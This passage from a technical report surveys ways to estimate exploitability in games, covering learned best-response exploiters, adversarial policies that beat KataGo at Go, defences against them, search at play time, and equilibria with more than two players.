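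The idea also works outside poker. In *PokaiTrainer* (2026), a project on competitive Pokémon, an opponent receives the agent's strategy at every decision and picks the best reply under a fixed local evaluation. On a scale from −1 to 1, the reply gains an average of 0.0004 per decision when the agent randomises as its solver recommends, and 0.117 when the agent always plays its most likely action. These gains are calculated in the agent's own model of the game, so they do not account for moves that the model leaves out or errors in the network that evaluates positions. The opponent's win rate in real games gives a proper lower bound on exploitability, but with 256 games per setting it has a margin of error of about six percentage points, which could hide a modest weakness.

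### Learning the best response

The weak point of local best response is its fixed guess about the rest of the game, which someone has to design anew for each game. Timbers and colleagues replaced the guess with learning. Their method, ISMCTS-BR, builds on the tree search and self-training of AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that taught itself Go and chess. To choose a move, the exploiter repeats these steps many times:

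1. Use the tested policy to compute the exact probability of every hidden state, given what the opponent has done so far, and draw one at random.
2. Play forward from that state. The exploiter favours moves that have gone well so far, that its policy network recommends or that it has seldom tried. The opponent's moves come from the policy under test.
3. On reaching a situation that is not yet in the tree, add it, and let a value network estimate the final result.
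4. Pass the estimate back to every situation along the path.

After searching, the exploiter favors the moves it tried most often. The value network trains on the results of finished games, and the policy network learns to predict the moves that the search chose. The tree has one node per information set, not one per state, so the exploiter cannot use the hidden cards it drew for the simulation. Earlier versions of this search drew hidden states with the wrong probabilities, so they did not converge to a best response even with unlimited time.

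The method needs a list of all possible hidden states. In hold'em the list has at most 1,326 hands, but in a game like Stratego, where each player hides a whole army, it would be far too long. Each experiment also used roughly 132 of Google's specialised processors.

Where the exact answer is known, the method usually comes close to it. According to the final version of the paper, from 2022, it won 98% of the maximum possible amount from a uniformly random player in Leduc poker, 95 to 97% in three small versions of Goofspiel, and 96 to 99% in small versions of the board game Scotland Yard. It won a similar share from less obvious opponents, the policies CFR+ produced in ten iterations. In heads-up limit hold'em, Timbers and colleagues could compare it with both the exact value and local best response. The figures are in mbb/g, summed over both seats.

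| Policy under test | Exact NashConv | ISMCTS-BR | Local best response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always fold | 1,500 | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| Always call | 2,330 | 2,270 (97%) | 2,310 (99%) |
| Uniformly random | 8,800 | 7,960 (90%) | 5,690 (65%) |

Local best response performs best against a player who always calls, because its assumption about later betting is then exactly right. The assumption is wrong against a random player, and the method misses a third of the possible winnings.

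The learned method can fail too, and its failures are harder to predict. In the first version of their paper, from 2020, Timbers and colleagues reported that it found 69% of the winnings available against the player who always calls, and 99% against the random player. In the 2022 version, the figures were 97% and 90%. In the early tests, the method also did worse when it stored its estimates in a neural network instead of a table. Against a random player in Leduc poker, it found 99.6% of the winnings with a table and 86% with a network. In liar's dice, the figures were 97% and 94%. Someone testing a policy of unknown exploitability could not have seen these shortfalls.

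More computation does not always give a better bound. Timbers and colleagues also ran ISMCTS-BR against a reconstruction of Slumbot 2016, and it won 1,259 mbb per hand. Local best response, which uses less computation, had won 522 and 763 when it could choose its action in every round, but it won 4,020 when Lisý and Bowling used their knowledge of poker to restrict it to checking and calling in the first two rounds.

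A learned exploiter also shows how hard a weakness is to find. In Leduc poker, a policy from seven iterations of CFR+ has an exploitability of 1.01, and a player who always folds has an exploitability of 1. The two are almost equally exploitable, but the exploiter took longer to learn to beat the CFR+ policy.

### A change of training in Go

The most instructive tests were in Go, which has no hidden states to track. Timbers and colleagues trained two programs in the style of AlphaZero that differed in how they learned to evaluate positions. The first won only 23% of its games against the second. The exploiter won about 20% of its games against the first program and about 40% against the second. They concluded that the first program was less exploitable, even though it was weaker in direct play.

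The results don't fully support this conclusion. With colours alternating, a copy of either program would win half of its games against the original, so an exploiter that wins 20% or 40% has not found any weakness. The two results show that one program is harder for this exploiter to beat, but not how exploitable either program is.

Timbers and colleagues then changed only the training schedule. AlphaZero programs search before each move, and they play worse with less search. The exploiter first trained against a version that ran one simulation per move, then against versions with 10, 50, 100, 200, 400 and finally the full 800. With this schedule it won around 90% of its games. An exploiter with a losing record had become one that won nine games out of ten, although neither the rules nor the search method had changed. (Other exploiters have since beaten Go programs of superhuman strength,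 which the next section discusses.)

### Training an ordinary learner as the exploiter

Most researchers do not have 132 specialised processors, so they train a standard reinforcement learning algorithm against the frozen policy, as PSRO does, using only the results of play.

In *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach for Finding Non-Exploitable Strategies*, Ding, Su and colleagues (2022) trained NFSP, PSRO and several other methods on six two-player video games, for 50,000 games each, and then trained a Q-learning exploiter against each result. The table gives the exploiter's best average score against the least exploited run of each method. Every game is symmetric, so a positive score proves that the strategy is exploitable. Nash DQN, the method they proposed, learns the value of each pair of simultaneous moves and solves a small matrix game at every step.

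| Game | Against NFSP | Against PSRO | Against Nash DQN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boxing | 27.6 | 85.2 | −74.6 |
| Double Dunk | 2.6 | 7.0 | −0.3 |
| Pong | 3.6 | 5.0 | −1.7 |
| Tennis | 3.1 | 3.5 | −0.4 |
| Surround | 1.3 | 1.7 | 1.0 |
| Slime Volleyball | 0.6 | 0.0 | 0.2 |

The exploiters beat NFSP in all six games and PSRO in five, which fits the poor results both methods had when Rudolph and colleagues measured their exploitability exactly. The exploiters also revealed specific faults, such as a Boxing agent trained by plain self-play that had learned to stand in a corner and avoid contact. This may work against opponents that don't seek it out, but the exploiter found it there and won easily.

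The negative scores in the last column don't show that Nash DQN's policies are unexploitable, although Ding and colleagues read them that way. In Boxing, the exploiter lost by 74.6 points when a copy of the policy would have drawn, so training had not brought the exploiter even to the copy's level. They also trained some exploiters five times longer, and the policies held up in every game tested except Double Dunk. This makes easy exploits unlikely in the other games but doesn't rule out ones that are harder to find.

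*Beyond Reasoning* (Dewey, Botyánszki et al., 2025) applied the same approach to Solly, an agent for a reduced version of Liar's Poker, in which players bid on how often a digit occurs in everyone's hidden hands. A separate exploiter was trained for each seat, for a million steps. In the two-player game, the exploiter won $12 ± 3 per 100 hands at a dollar a hand, so Solly's exploitability is at least about $0.12 per hand. Experienced human players, including veterans of the 1980s Wall Street games, had won $4 ± 10 per 100 hands, which was too uncertain to show whether Solly had any weakness.

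In the three-player game, an exploiter seated with two copies of Solly earned about 1.0 per round against an early version and about 0.25 against late ones, where 2 is the maximum. What such a number means with more than two players is a separate question. Dewey and colleagues present the fall as a sign that Solly became less exploitable during training. They may be right, but the exploiters always had a million steps, and Solly's weaknesses may only have become harder to find in that time. A network four times as wide did no better, which they take as proof that network size was not the limit, but this doesn't show whether a longer run or a different algorithm would have done better.

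Holeček and Lisý use a more careful version of the procedure for 13-card Goofspiel and for Battleship on a 5×5 board. For each seat of a frozen policy, they train ten PPO exploiters from different random starts, for 3,000 gradient steps each. They play 100,000 games with each exploiter, keep the best result for each seat and add the two results together. They repeat this for ten training runs of each method, and treat the results as comparable only with others obtained on the same budget.

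Holeček and Lisý also mark any result where the exploiters earn less than the policy earns against itself, which means the search fell short of a best response. This never happened when they used the best of ten exploiters. When they used the average of the ten, it happened only for their strongest Goofspiel agent, in two of its ten training runs.

Equal budgets make comparisons fairer, but two lower bounds still can't show which of two policies is more exploitable. In Goofspiel, that agent had a lower bound of 0.17 on NashConv, against 0.36 for the same learning method without the model of the game. The first agent could still be the more exploitable one if its flaws are larger but harder to find.

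### What a credible estimate reports

In large games, many researchers still rely on head-to-head results, which Fan and Farina call the standard measure for such games. Researchers who do train exploiters vary widely in the resources they give them, as the table shows.

| Work | What the exploiter knows about the policy | Search budget | Check on the exploiter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lisý and Bowling | Action probabilities for every hand | No training; 100,000 hands of play | Players with a known best response |
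| Timbers and colleagues | Action probabilities; in Go, those of the network without its search | 100,000 training steps on about 132 processors | Exact values in small games and limit hold'em |
| Ding and colleagues | Results of play | 10,000 games, three random starts per policy | Exact equilibria of two small random games |
| Dewey and colleagues | Results of play | 1 million steps per seat | A wider network |
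| Holeček and Lisý | Results of play | 3,000 gradient steps, ten random starts per seat | The policy's result against itself |

A reader cannot interpret a low exploitability estimate without knowing the exploiter's training budget, as the change from 20% or 40% to 90% in Go shows. Plotting the exploiter's winnings against its training time helps, because a curve still rising at the end means the search stopped too early. The training schedule matters as much as how long training lasts.

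An exploiter that knows the opponent's action probabilities can work out which hands the opponent is likely to hold, while one that sees only results has to learn this from experience. Exploitability is defined for an exploiter that knows the whole policy, so one with less access is at a disadvantage. When a program returns only sampled actions, Lisý and Bowling query it repeatedly and estimate the probabilities from the samples. If the estimates are poor, the exploiter plays worse, but the bound still holds.

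Exploiters need to be trained from several random starts because training can fail by chance, and the estimate depends on how their results are combined. For Holeček and Lisý's Goofspiel agent, the average of the ten exploiters gives a bound of 0.09, while the best gives 0.17. The best is the right choice because one successful exploiter is enough to prove a weakness, but its measured winnings are likely to be inflated by luck. In Goofspiel, 100,000 games leave so little noise that this hardly matters. In no-limit hold'em, the margin of error after 100,000 hands can be about ±115 mbb/g. With that much noise, the best of ten exploiters that all break even would appear to win about 90 mbb/g, more than a professional hopes to win. Choosing the best exploiter on one set of games and reporting its winnings on a fresh set avoids this bias.

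Using more than one kind of exploiter also helps. Each gives a valid lower bound on exploitability, so the largest is valid too, and one method may do well where another does poorly. The better bound came from a hand-made method for Slumbot 2016 and from a learned one for the random player in limit hold'em.

Finally, the exploiter needs testing on a game with a known answer, preferably against a policy as strong as the one being evaluated. Random and always-calling players are easy to beat, so a score of 98% against them is a poor guide to an exploiter's performance against a strong policy. Timbers and colleagues note that percentages also become unstable as exploitability approaches zero, because a tiny absolute error is then a large share of the total.

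Ding and colleagues ran the more demanding test by computing exact equilibria of two small random games and training their exploiter against them. In the first game, a best response earns 0.29 per game and the exploiter earned 0.26. In the second, a best response earns 0.13 and the exploiter earned 0.04. Luck over the 1,000 test games could explain the first shortfall but probably not the second. Against Nash DQN in the second game, the exploiter earned 0.14. If the exploiter is a true best response, Nash DQN's policy is within 0.01 of equilibrium. If it falls as far short as it did against the equilibrium, the policy is perhaps 0.1 away.

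## Does strong play imply low exploitability, or the reverse?

The limit hold'em programs that Johanson and colleagues measured ranked differently by tournament results than by worst-case losses, but even the best of them could be exploited for 135 mbb/g. A program far stronger than any human might be less exploitable. Go is a natural test of this because both players see the whole board, its programs have long outplayed professionals, and they learn through self-play, which one would expect to expose any simple trick.

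### The attack on KataGo

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) attacks KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo combines a neural network, which suggests moves and estimates KataGo's chance of winning, with a search that looks ahead from the current position. Go programmers measure search in visits, roughly the number of positions the program examines per move. At 4,096 visits, KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players.

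The attack adapts KataGo's own training method:

1. Freeze a copy of KataGo, the victim. Let a new network with random weights play against it and learn only from its own moves.
2. When the new network searches ahead, use the victim's network to predict the victim's replies.
3. Start with an early, weak version of KataGo. Each time the attacker wins often enough, switch to a later version or allow the victim more visits.

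The attacker can run the victim's network on any position but never sees its weights. During the game, the attacker can only place stones or pass.

Wang and colleagues' first attacker won 99.9% of its games against a KataGo that played without search. It had trained for only 20 GPU-days (days of work by one graphics processor), or 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo. It won by getting KataGo to pass too early. Two consecutive passes end the game, and the attacker was then ahead under the strict scoring rules of computer Go. The researchers next barred KataGo from passing while a pass could still change the result. The attacker lost all 1,000 games against this patched version, so they trained another attacker against it.

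The new attacker leads KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then captures the whole ring. For most of the game KataGo puts its own chance of winning above 99%, and it often notices the danger only one move before the capture. The attack also works against KataGo without the patch:

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
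| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

At ten million visits, KataGo takes more than an hour per move on expensive home hardware. Training the attacker took 2,223 GPU-days, 14% as many as training KataGo. The attacker wins 97.3% of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits. If a win counts 1 and a loss −1, its average gain is about 0.95, close to the maximum, so KataGo at that setting is almost as exploitable as a program can be.

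The attacker is a poor Go player. It beats KataGo, which beats professionals, but it loses to amateurs. Wang and colleagues cite an earlier argument that such cycles should fade as players get stronger, but this one includes a superhuman player.

An expert Go player on Wang and colleagues' team studied the attacker's games and learned to carry out the same ring attack without a computer's help. This player won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, and won even after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, which would let a human professional beat practically anyone. Other people have since used the attack against several other leading Go programs. KataGo had been public since 2019, and many professionals used it for practice and analysis, but Wang and colleagues know of nobody who had found the weakness before.

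### Defences that held until someone trained against them

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its training games from positions with a ring attack under way. In May 2023, the original attacker won none of 50 games against the then-current version of KataGo with 32 visits. After another 1,155 GPU-days of training, the attacker won 47% of its games against that version with 4,096 visits, using a slightly different ring.

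Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences. The first was to use later versions of KataGo, which had trained on many more ring positions. The second was a nine-round arms race, in which they trained KataGo against the latest attacker and then the attacker against the improved KataGo. The third was to replace KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up its picture of the board from small neighbourhoods, with a transformer, in case convolutions made long rings hard to recognise. The table shows how newly trained attackers did against each defence.

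| Defence | Attack | Victim's visits | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring positions, December 2023 version | "Gift" of two stones | 512 | 91% |
| Ring positions, December 2023 version | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Ring positions, May 2024 version | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine-round arms race | Ring, last attacker of the race | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine-round arms race | Ring, attacker from outside the race | 512 | 81% |
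| Transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

In the gift attack, KataGo needlessly gives up two stones and then cannot recapture because of the rule against repeating a position. The gift attacker needed 6% of the computation that went into its victim, and the attacker from outside the arms race needed less than 5%. The final KataGo of the arms race had no trouble with any of the eight earlier attackers, so it had learned to stop particular attacks but not the strategy they share. People find the variants equally easy to defend against.

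The transformer result is good evidence that the vulnerability does not come from the convolutional design. The original attacker was never trained against the transformer, yet it won 2.5% of games against it at 512 visits. Tseng and colleagues suspect the cause is self-play, because a program explores little when its opponent plays the same way it does, and they suggest population methods such as PSRO. Nobody has shown that PSRO works at this scale, and it did poorly in the much smaller games where Rudolph and colleagues measured it exactly.

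An attacker that wins 42% of its games does worse than a copy of the victim would, so that win rate does not prove that KataGo is exploitable. Similarly, *Beyond the Board*, a summary of this work by the research group FAR.AI, reports that the attacker that won 65% at 4,096 visits won 27% at 65,536. These results still reveal a blind spot, because a player that amateurs can beat should not win a quarter of its games against a superhuman one. Exploitability misses this because it doesn't measure how weak the attacker is against other opponents.

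KataGo's developer, commenting on *Beyond the Board*, also classed the attacks on the transformer and on the network produced by the arms race as ring attacks. In July 2026 the KataGo project released its first official version that supports transformers, and it plans to use them for self-play too. The new models are stronger and more efficient, but Tseng and colleagues' experiment gives no reason to expect the new architecture to remove the weakness.

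### One losing line is as bad as resigning

Exploitability is a crude measure in a game like chess. Timbers and colleagues point out that if clever play can reach a single flaw in a strong chess program, that program is as exploitable as one that always resigns.

If a chess program always plays the same move in the same position, the opponent's moves alone decide how the game goes, because chess has no chance or hidden information. Anyone who knows a winning line can therefore repeat it in every game. For each colour, the best response either wins every game or never wins. If perfect play in chess leads to a draw, the program's exploitability can only be 0, 1/2 or 1. If one line beats the program as White and another beats it as Black, its exploitability is 1, even if nobody will ever find either line.

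In poker, chance limits how much an opponent can gain from a single flaw. A player who misplays one hand loses money from that mistake only when the hand comes up, so the average loss is small. Randomising has a similar effect in chess. If a program picks among ten sound openings with equal probability and misplays only one of them, the best response wins one game in ten.

Timbers and colleagues suggest measuring how much training an exploiter needs. This measure distinguishes the two chess programs, since any learner beats the one that resigns immediately. Tseng and colleagues adopted it as one of their definitions of robustness.

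An exploiter that never wins gets no signal to learn from. The chess exploiter that Timbers and colleagues trained beat an early version of its opponent but no later version, which they attribute to this lack of signal. Their Go exploiter succeeded by leaving dead stones on the board, which computer scoring counts but human players would remove. When an exploiter needs little training, the reason may therefore be a scoring convention.

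The compute needed to find an exploit also depends on who is attacking and what they already know. Training the first attacker against KataGo took 20 GPU-days. After a patch that barely changed KataGo's playing strength, training a second attacker took 2,223 GPU-days, though part of the increase comes from training it against victims that search. The human expert needed no GPU-days, only a collection of game records. The compute used to train an attacker is therefore an upper limit on the least compute needed to find an exploit.

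The amount of search can even change which of two programs is harder to exploit. The defence from the arms race made KataGo harder to exploit at 4,096 visits but not at 256. At 256 visits, the outside attacker won more than 60% of games against the defended KataGo after 500 GPU-days, sooner than the original attacker had learned to beat the undefended one. At 4,096 visits, the outside attacker never won more than 4% of games, whereas the original attacker had quickly learned to beat the undefended KataGo at that setting too.

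### What an equilibrium policy leaves on the table

An equilibrium policy, by contrast, is safe but may win almost nothing from a poor player. *AlphaExploitem* measures this by playing near-equilibrium policies against simple scripted opponents and comparing the policies' winnings with what a best response would win. The table gives some of the results for Leduc poker, in big blinds per hand.

| Opponent | Equilibrium policy wins | Best response wins | Share |
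|---|---|---|---|
| Folds 95% of the time | 0.58 | 1.09 | 53% |
| Always calls | 0.64 | 1.47 | 44% |
| Chooses at random | 0.66 | 2.38 | 28% |
| Raises 95% of the time | 0.37 | 2.37 | 15% |
| Very cautious | 0.03 | 0.60 | 5% |
| Average of all eight training opponents | 0.41 | 1.53 | 27% |

In Kuhn poker, the equilibrium policy breaks even against a scripted opponent that bets and calls only with the king, while a best response wins a quarter of a chip per hand. Every choice this opponent makes also occurs in some equilibrium, and only the proportions are wrong. Against an equilibrium policy, such choices do as well as the alternatives, so the opponent loses nothing by always making the same one.

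The agent in *AlphaExploitem* tries to win more by adapting to its opponent. It reads a record of earlier hands against the same opponent, and it trained against past versions of itself and a set of scripted weak players. In Leduc it won 1.10 big blinds per hand against the eight training opponents, 72% of the maximum, and 1.16 against twelve new opponents, 60% of the maximum. With the record of earlier hands blanked out, it won 0.54 and 0.52, so about half of its profit came from adapting.

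Adapting to an opponent carries a risk, as rock-paper-scissors shows. Suppose an opponent plays rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter each. A player who plays paper with probability $\lambda$ and the uniform policy otherwise wins $0.25\lambda$ on average and has an exploitability of $\lambda$, so each point of profit exposes the player to four points of possible loss. Against an opponent who always plays rock, the same mixture wins $\lambda$, so each point of profit exposes the player to only one point of possible loss. A given profit therefore requires less risk against a weaker opponent.

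It is hard to say how exploitable the *AlphaExploitem* agent is. It came close to breaking even against the equilibrium policy, but an equilibrium policy does not try to exploit mistakes. Another opponent could play badly for fifty hands, wait for the agent to adjust, and then punish the adjustment. The scripted opponents could not do this, since none of them reacts to the agent. One of them, in Kuhn poker, switches style every fifty hands, but on a fixed schedule. Both games are also tiny, and writing a varied set of weak players for full hold'em would be harder.

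### Judging Ataraxos and the Generals.io agent

Stratego is too large for the exact methods. Each player secretly arranges 40 pieces in one of more than 10³³ possible ways. In *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025) trained a Stratego program, Ataraxos, for a few thousand dollars. It learns by self-play, with strong regularisation towards randomness and large updates early in training, and less of both later. They tested it against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion.

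The match lasted 20 games over three weeks. Niemeijer knew the program would not adapt, could prepare between games, and earned an extra \$100 for each win and \$50 for each draw. Ataraxos won 15 games, drew 4 and lost 1. It then won 38 of 40 games against visitors to the 2025 world championship. In Barrage Stratego, the shorter variant, another version beat three of the four top-ranked players in series of 50 games.

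*Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) describes an agent for Generals.io, an online strategy game in which players expand armies across a grid and see only the area around their own territory. The agent trained for seven days on four GPUs, then played on the public ladder for two months. It led all ten weekly standings and won 946 of its 1,147 rated games. It also beat the two highest-rated humans, by 189 games to 67 and 32 games to 18.

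The site's displayed rating depends on a hidden uncertainty figure, so Straka and colleagues recomputed ratings from all 173,776 ranked games of the period. The agent came first under every method. Under one version of the Elo calculation, it was 154 points ahead of the next player, which implies an expected score of about 71% in a match between them. They call the agent superhuman in the sense that it ranked first on the ladder and in the recomputed ratings, and was ahead of opponents in every rating band and of the two strongest humans.

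These results are strong evidence that both programs play better than the best current human players, but weak evidence about how exploitable the programs are. Niemeijer lost an average of 0.7 points per game, counting a loss as −1, so his games give only the trivial lower bound of zero. He did try to find a weakness, which makes the match more informative than ordinary games, but he played only 20 games, while a trained exploiter plays thousands. The best Generals.io player played 256 games and won 67, but that total doesn't show whether he was doing better by the end.

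KataGo had a similar record before 2022, with superhuman play and years of use by strong players who were not trying to break it. A rating would not have exposed its weakness either, because the ring attacker loses to amateurs and would have ranked near the bottom of any ladder. The next test is to freeze each program and train an attacker against it. This should be feasible for the Generals.io agent, since Straka and colleagues have released their training code and a simulator that runs more than 40 million turns per second on one graphics processor.

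### Search at play time

KataGo and Ataraxos both search before they move, so the policy they play differs from the network's policy, and exploitability is a property of the policy they play. Extra search made KataGo harder to exploit in Go, but search can make a good policy worse in a game with hidden information.

Kubicek, Lisý and Sandholm (2026), in *Test-time Reinforcement Learning in Imperfect Information Games*, explain this with a version of matching pennies. Player 2 secretly chooses heads or tails, and player 1 guesses which. Player 1 wins one point for correctly guessing heads, two for correctly guessing tails, and nothing for a wrong guess. In equilibrium, both players choose heads two thirds of the time, and player 1 wins 2/3 of a point on average.

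Suppose player 1 searches when it is time to guess, correctly assuming that player 2 follows the equilibrium. Guessing heads is worth 2/3 × 1 and guessing tails is worth 1/3 × 2. These are equal, so the search may return any policy, including "always tails". If player 2 then switches to heads, player 1 wins nothing. The search started from a perfect policy and a correct belief, yet produced a policy with the largest possible shortfall.

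A known remedy, safe re-solving, lets the opponent choose, before the part of the game being searched, whether to play on or to stop and take what a best response would have earned against the original policy. In the example, player 2 can stop and concede 2/3 with either coin. If player 1 guesses heads with probability $q$, player 2 concedes $q$ by playing on with heads and $2(1-q)$ with tails. One of these amounts is below 2/3 unless $q = 2/3$, so the search has to return the equilibrium. In general, an exact solution of the modified game is never more exploitable than the original policy.

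Kubicek and colleagues tested how well this holds when a policy-gradient learner does the re-solving. They used three games small enough to measure exploitability exactly: five-card Goofspiel, Leduc poker and Battleship on a 2×2 board. For each game they took a policy from near the start, the middle and the end of training, re-solved at every decision, and merged the results into one policy. The weak policies became much less exploitable. But in Goofspiel and Leduc, safe re-solving made the strongest policies slightly more exploitable, even with extra time.

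Their explanation is that the guarantee applies only to exact solutions. Each re-solve stops early, and its errors carry over into the next. The payoff for stopping is a learned estimate, and the hidden states come from a learned model, so both add noise. A policy already close to equilibrium has little to gain from search and can easily lose more to these errors.

A safeguard that needs less computation is to limit how far the search can move the policy. Kubicek and colleagues did this by holding the magnet fixed during the search. When they let the magnet move in rock-paper-scissors and the coin game, the search drifted towards a best response to the assumed opponent, which is highly exploitable. Ataraxos also limits how far the policy moves, by taking only one update step per decision. Neither method rules out an increase in exploitability.

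In larger games, exploitability could not be computed exactly, so the methods could only be compared by win rate. An agent using search won more than 80% of its Battleship games against an opponent without search, and methods without the safety guarantee often did better than safe re-solving. A developer choosing by match results would therefore often pick a method that can make a policy more exploitable, with no exact way to check whether it had.

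## What changes with more than two players or payoffs that are not opposed?

NashConv has the same definition for any number of players and any payoffs, and it is still zero exactly at a Nash equilibrium. Outside two-player zero-sum games, though, a NashConv of zero is no longer enough to predict how well a player will do.

### Two drivers

Two drivers meet on a narrow road, and each must keep to their own left or right. If both keep left or both keep right, they pass safely and get 1 point each. Otherwise, both get 0.

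| Driver 1 | Driver 2 | Payoff to each | NashConv |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | Left | 1 | 0 |
| Right | Right | 1 | 0 |
| Random | Random | 1/2 | 0 |
| Left | Right | 0 | 2 |

Against a driver who chooses at random, either rule works half the time, so the other driver gains nothing by switching. A pair that fails half the time therefore gets the same perfect NashConv score as a pair that never fails. In the last row, driver 1 follows the first equilibrium and driver 2 the second, so they do as badly as possible even though each policy comes from a perfect pair.

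In a two-player zero-sum game, players cannot miscoordinate by choosing different equilibria. Let $(x, y)$ and $(x', y')$ be two equilibria of a game with value $v$. Policy $x$ earns at least $v$ against any opponent, and $y'$ holds any opponent to at most $v$, so the pair $(x, y')$ yields exactly $v$ and neither player can gain by deviating. It therefore does not matter which equilibrium a solver finds, as long as the opponent also plays an equilibrium policy. *Which Nash Equilibrium?* (2026) compares the equilibria that different solvers select and finds that they perform differently only against opponents who deviate from equilibrium. The gap was 0.018 in Kuhn poker and at most 0.008 in the matrix games.

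A few other games share this property, including security games, in which a defender spreads guards over several targets and an attacker picks one to hit. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (2014) proves, by matching the game to a zero-sum one, that any defender policy from one equilibrium forms an equilibrium with any attacker policy from another. The defender's payoff can still depend on which equilibrium policy the attacker uses.

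Zero-sum payoffs don't help when there are three players. *Successful Nash Equilibrium Agent for a 3-Player Imperfect-Information Game* (2018) describes how to turn any two-player game into a three-player zero-sum game. For example, we can add a bystander to the road who makes no choices and loses 2 points when the drivers pass safely. All payoffs now sum to zero, but the drivers face the same problem as before.

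### An equilibrium policy can lose every game

Suppose three players each show heads or tails. If one differs from the other two, that player takes a point from each. If all three match, no one gains or loses points. The game is zero-sum and symmetric.

If everyone chooses at random, everyone breaks even on average. A player who changes strategy alone still faces two random opponents. Half the time the opponents differ from each other and the player loses a point. A quarter of the time the player is the odd one out and wins two. The player's average payoff is zero with either heads or tails, so NashConv is zero.

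Now let player 2 always show heads and player 3 always show tails, while player 1 keeps choosing at random. Player 1 always matches one of them, so the other is the odd one out, and player 1 loses a point in every game. Players 2 and 3 average half a point each. None of the three can do better by changing alone, so NashConv is zero again. Player 1 used the same policy in both equilibria.

In this game, player 1 loses equally with heads or tails, so no policy could have reduced the loss. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) notes that with more than two players, an equilibrium policy no longer guarantees a unique value. It also explains that NashConv misses the danger because the definition of equilibrium lets only one player deviate at a time, and two players who change together may gain when neither could gain alone. *Securing Equal Share* (2024) adds that equilibrium policies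 in multiplayer games give no meaningful guarantee against opponents who aren't playing an equilibrium.

### Choosing among equilibria

When players compute equilibria independently, their choices may not form an equilibrium together, and this problem gets worse as the number of equilibria grows. *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* (Brown and Sandholm, 2019) illustrates this with the Lemonade Stand Game, in which players pick points on a ring and want to be as far as possible from everyone else. The players are evenly spaced in every equilibrium, but there are infinitely many such spacings. Suppose three players each compute a different one. Player 1 takes 0° from the spacing 0°, 120°, 240°, player 2 takes 160° from the spacing 40°, 160°, 280°, and player 3 takes 320° from the spacing 80°, 200°, 320°. Players 1 and 3 are then only 40° apart instead of 120°.

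Learning adds a further complication because a learner can only estimate the payoffs. *Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) analyses Nash-Q, a method that solves a small matrix game at each state and passes the equilibrium payoffs back to earlier states. If a state has several equilibria, a small estimation error can change which one Nash-Q picks, and that change affects every earlier state.

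The paper's remedy is a fixed selection rule that favours the equilibrium whose worst-off player does best. If the selected payoffs change smoothly with the estimates, the learned values converge and exploitability goes to zero. The policies may still not converge. Keeping left and keeping right both give each driver 1 point, so the values could settle while the choice of side kept changing. Convergence to an equilibrium also doesn't ensure that the agents achieve their goals with the required probability, which needs a separate check.

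### Easy to check, hard to find

Linear programming solves two-player zero-sum matrix games in polynomial time, but no polynomial-time method is known for finding a Nash equilibrium in games in general. There is good reason to doubt that one exists, because Daskalakis, Goldberg and Papadimitriou proved in *The Complexity of Computing a Nash Equilibrium* that the problem is complete for the complexity class PPAD.

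The better-known theory of NP-hardness doesn't fit here because it concerns problems that may have no solution, and John Nash proved in 1951 that every finite game has an equilibrium. The class PPAD contains problems that always have a solution, for a reason that a road network can illustrate. If every junction in an enormous network of one-way roads has at most one road in and one road out, someone who starts at a junction with no road in must eventually reach one with no road out. But the route may pass through exponentially many junctions, and nobody knows a shortcut that always works. Finding an equilibrium is PPAD-complete, which means that a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem in the class. The first proof covered games with four or more players, and within months others had extended it to three players and then to two players whose payoffs are not opposed.

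With three players, computing an exact equilibrium can be hard even in tiny games. *Projected Exploitability Descent for Nash Equilibrium Computation in Multiplayer Imperfect-Information Games* (Ganzfried, 2026) considers three-player Kuhn poker with a deck of four or more cards. One exact method solves the four-card version in 1.1 seconds but could not solve the five-card version, which has 20 information sets per player, in eight hours. In two-player limit hold'em, which has more than ten trillion information sets, CFR+ came within 1 mbb/g of equilibrium.

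Checking a proposed answer remains easy, because it takes only one best response per player. Ganzfried therefore uses NashConv as something to minimise. Starting from uniform policies, his method repeats three steps:

1. Compute each player's best response to the other players' current policies.
2. Hold those responses fixed and find how a small change in each policy would alter NashConv.
3. Move every policy a little in the direction that lowers NashConv, then replace it with the nearest valid policy.

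NashConv is not convex in the policies, so descent on it may get stuck at a point where no small step lowers it and no equilibrium is near. The user would know, because NashConv would still be positive.

Ganzfried defines exploitability as the largest incentive any single player has to deviate, while this report averages the players' incentives. With three players, the largest incentive can be up to three times the average. He minimises the sum of the incentives rather than the largest one because the sum is smoother. In the five-card game, 20,000 steps of minimising the sum reduced the largest incentive to 0.0016, whereas minimising the largest incentive itself reduced it only to 0.0236.

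He compared the descent method with fictitious play and plain CFR, neither of which has a convergence guarantee in this game. In the five-card version, CFR improved rapidly for several hundred iterations and then got considerably worse. Fictitious play's exploitability fell quickly but kept oscillating, while the descent method improved slowly but almost steadily. In the six-card version, both older methods stayed ahead of it throughout. Fictitious play beat CFR in both games, the reverse of their usual order with two players. The best results came from running fictitious play for 1,000 iterations and then refining its least exploitable policies by descent, which brought exploitability well below 0.0001. This is good evidence for one family of very small games, but the method stores the sequence form in memory, and even three-player Leduc poker is too large for that.

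*ApproxED* applies the same idea to games with continuous actions, where the best responses themselves have to be learned. One of its two methods trains a network that takes the current policies as input and returns a response for each player, so it doesn't have to relearn the responses each time the policies change. Because learned responses may not be optimal, training reduces only a lower bound on exploitability, and reaching zero doesn't prove equilibrium.

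### What no-regret learners reach

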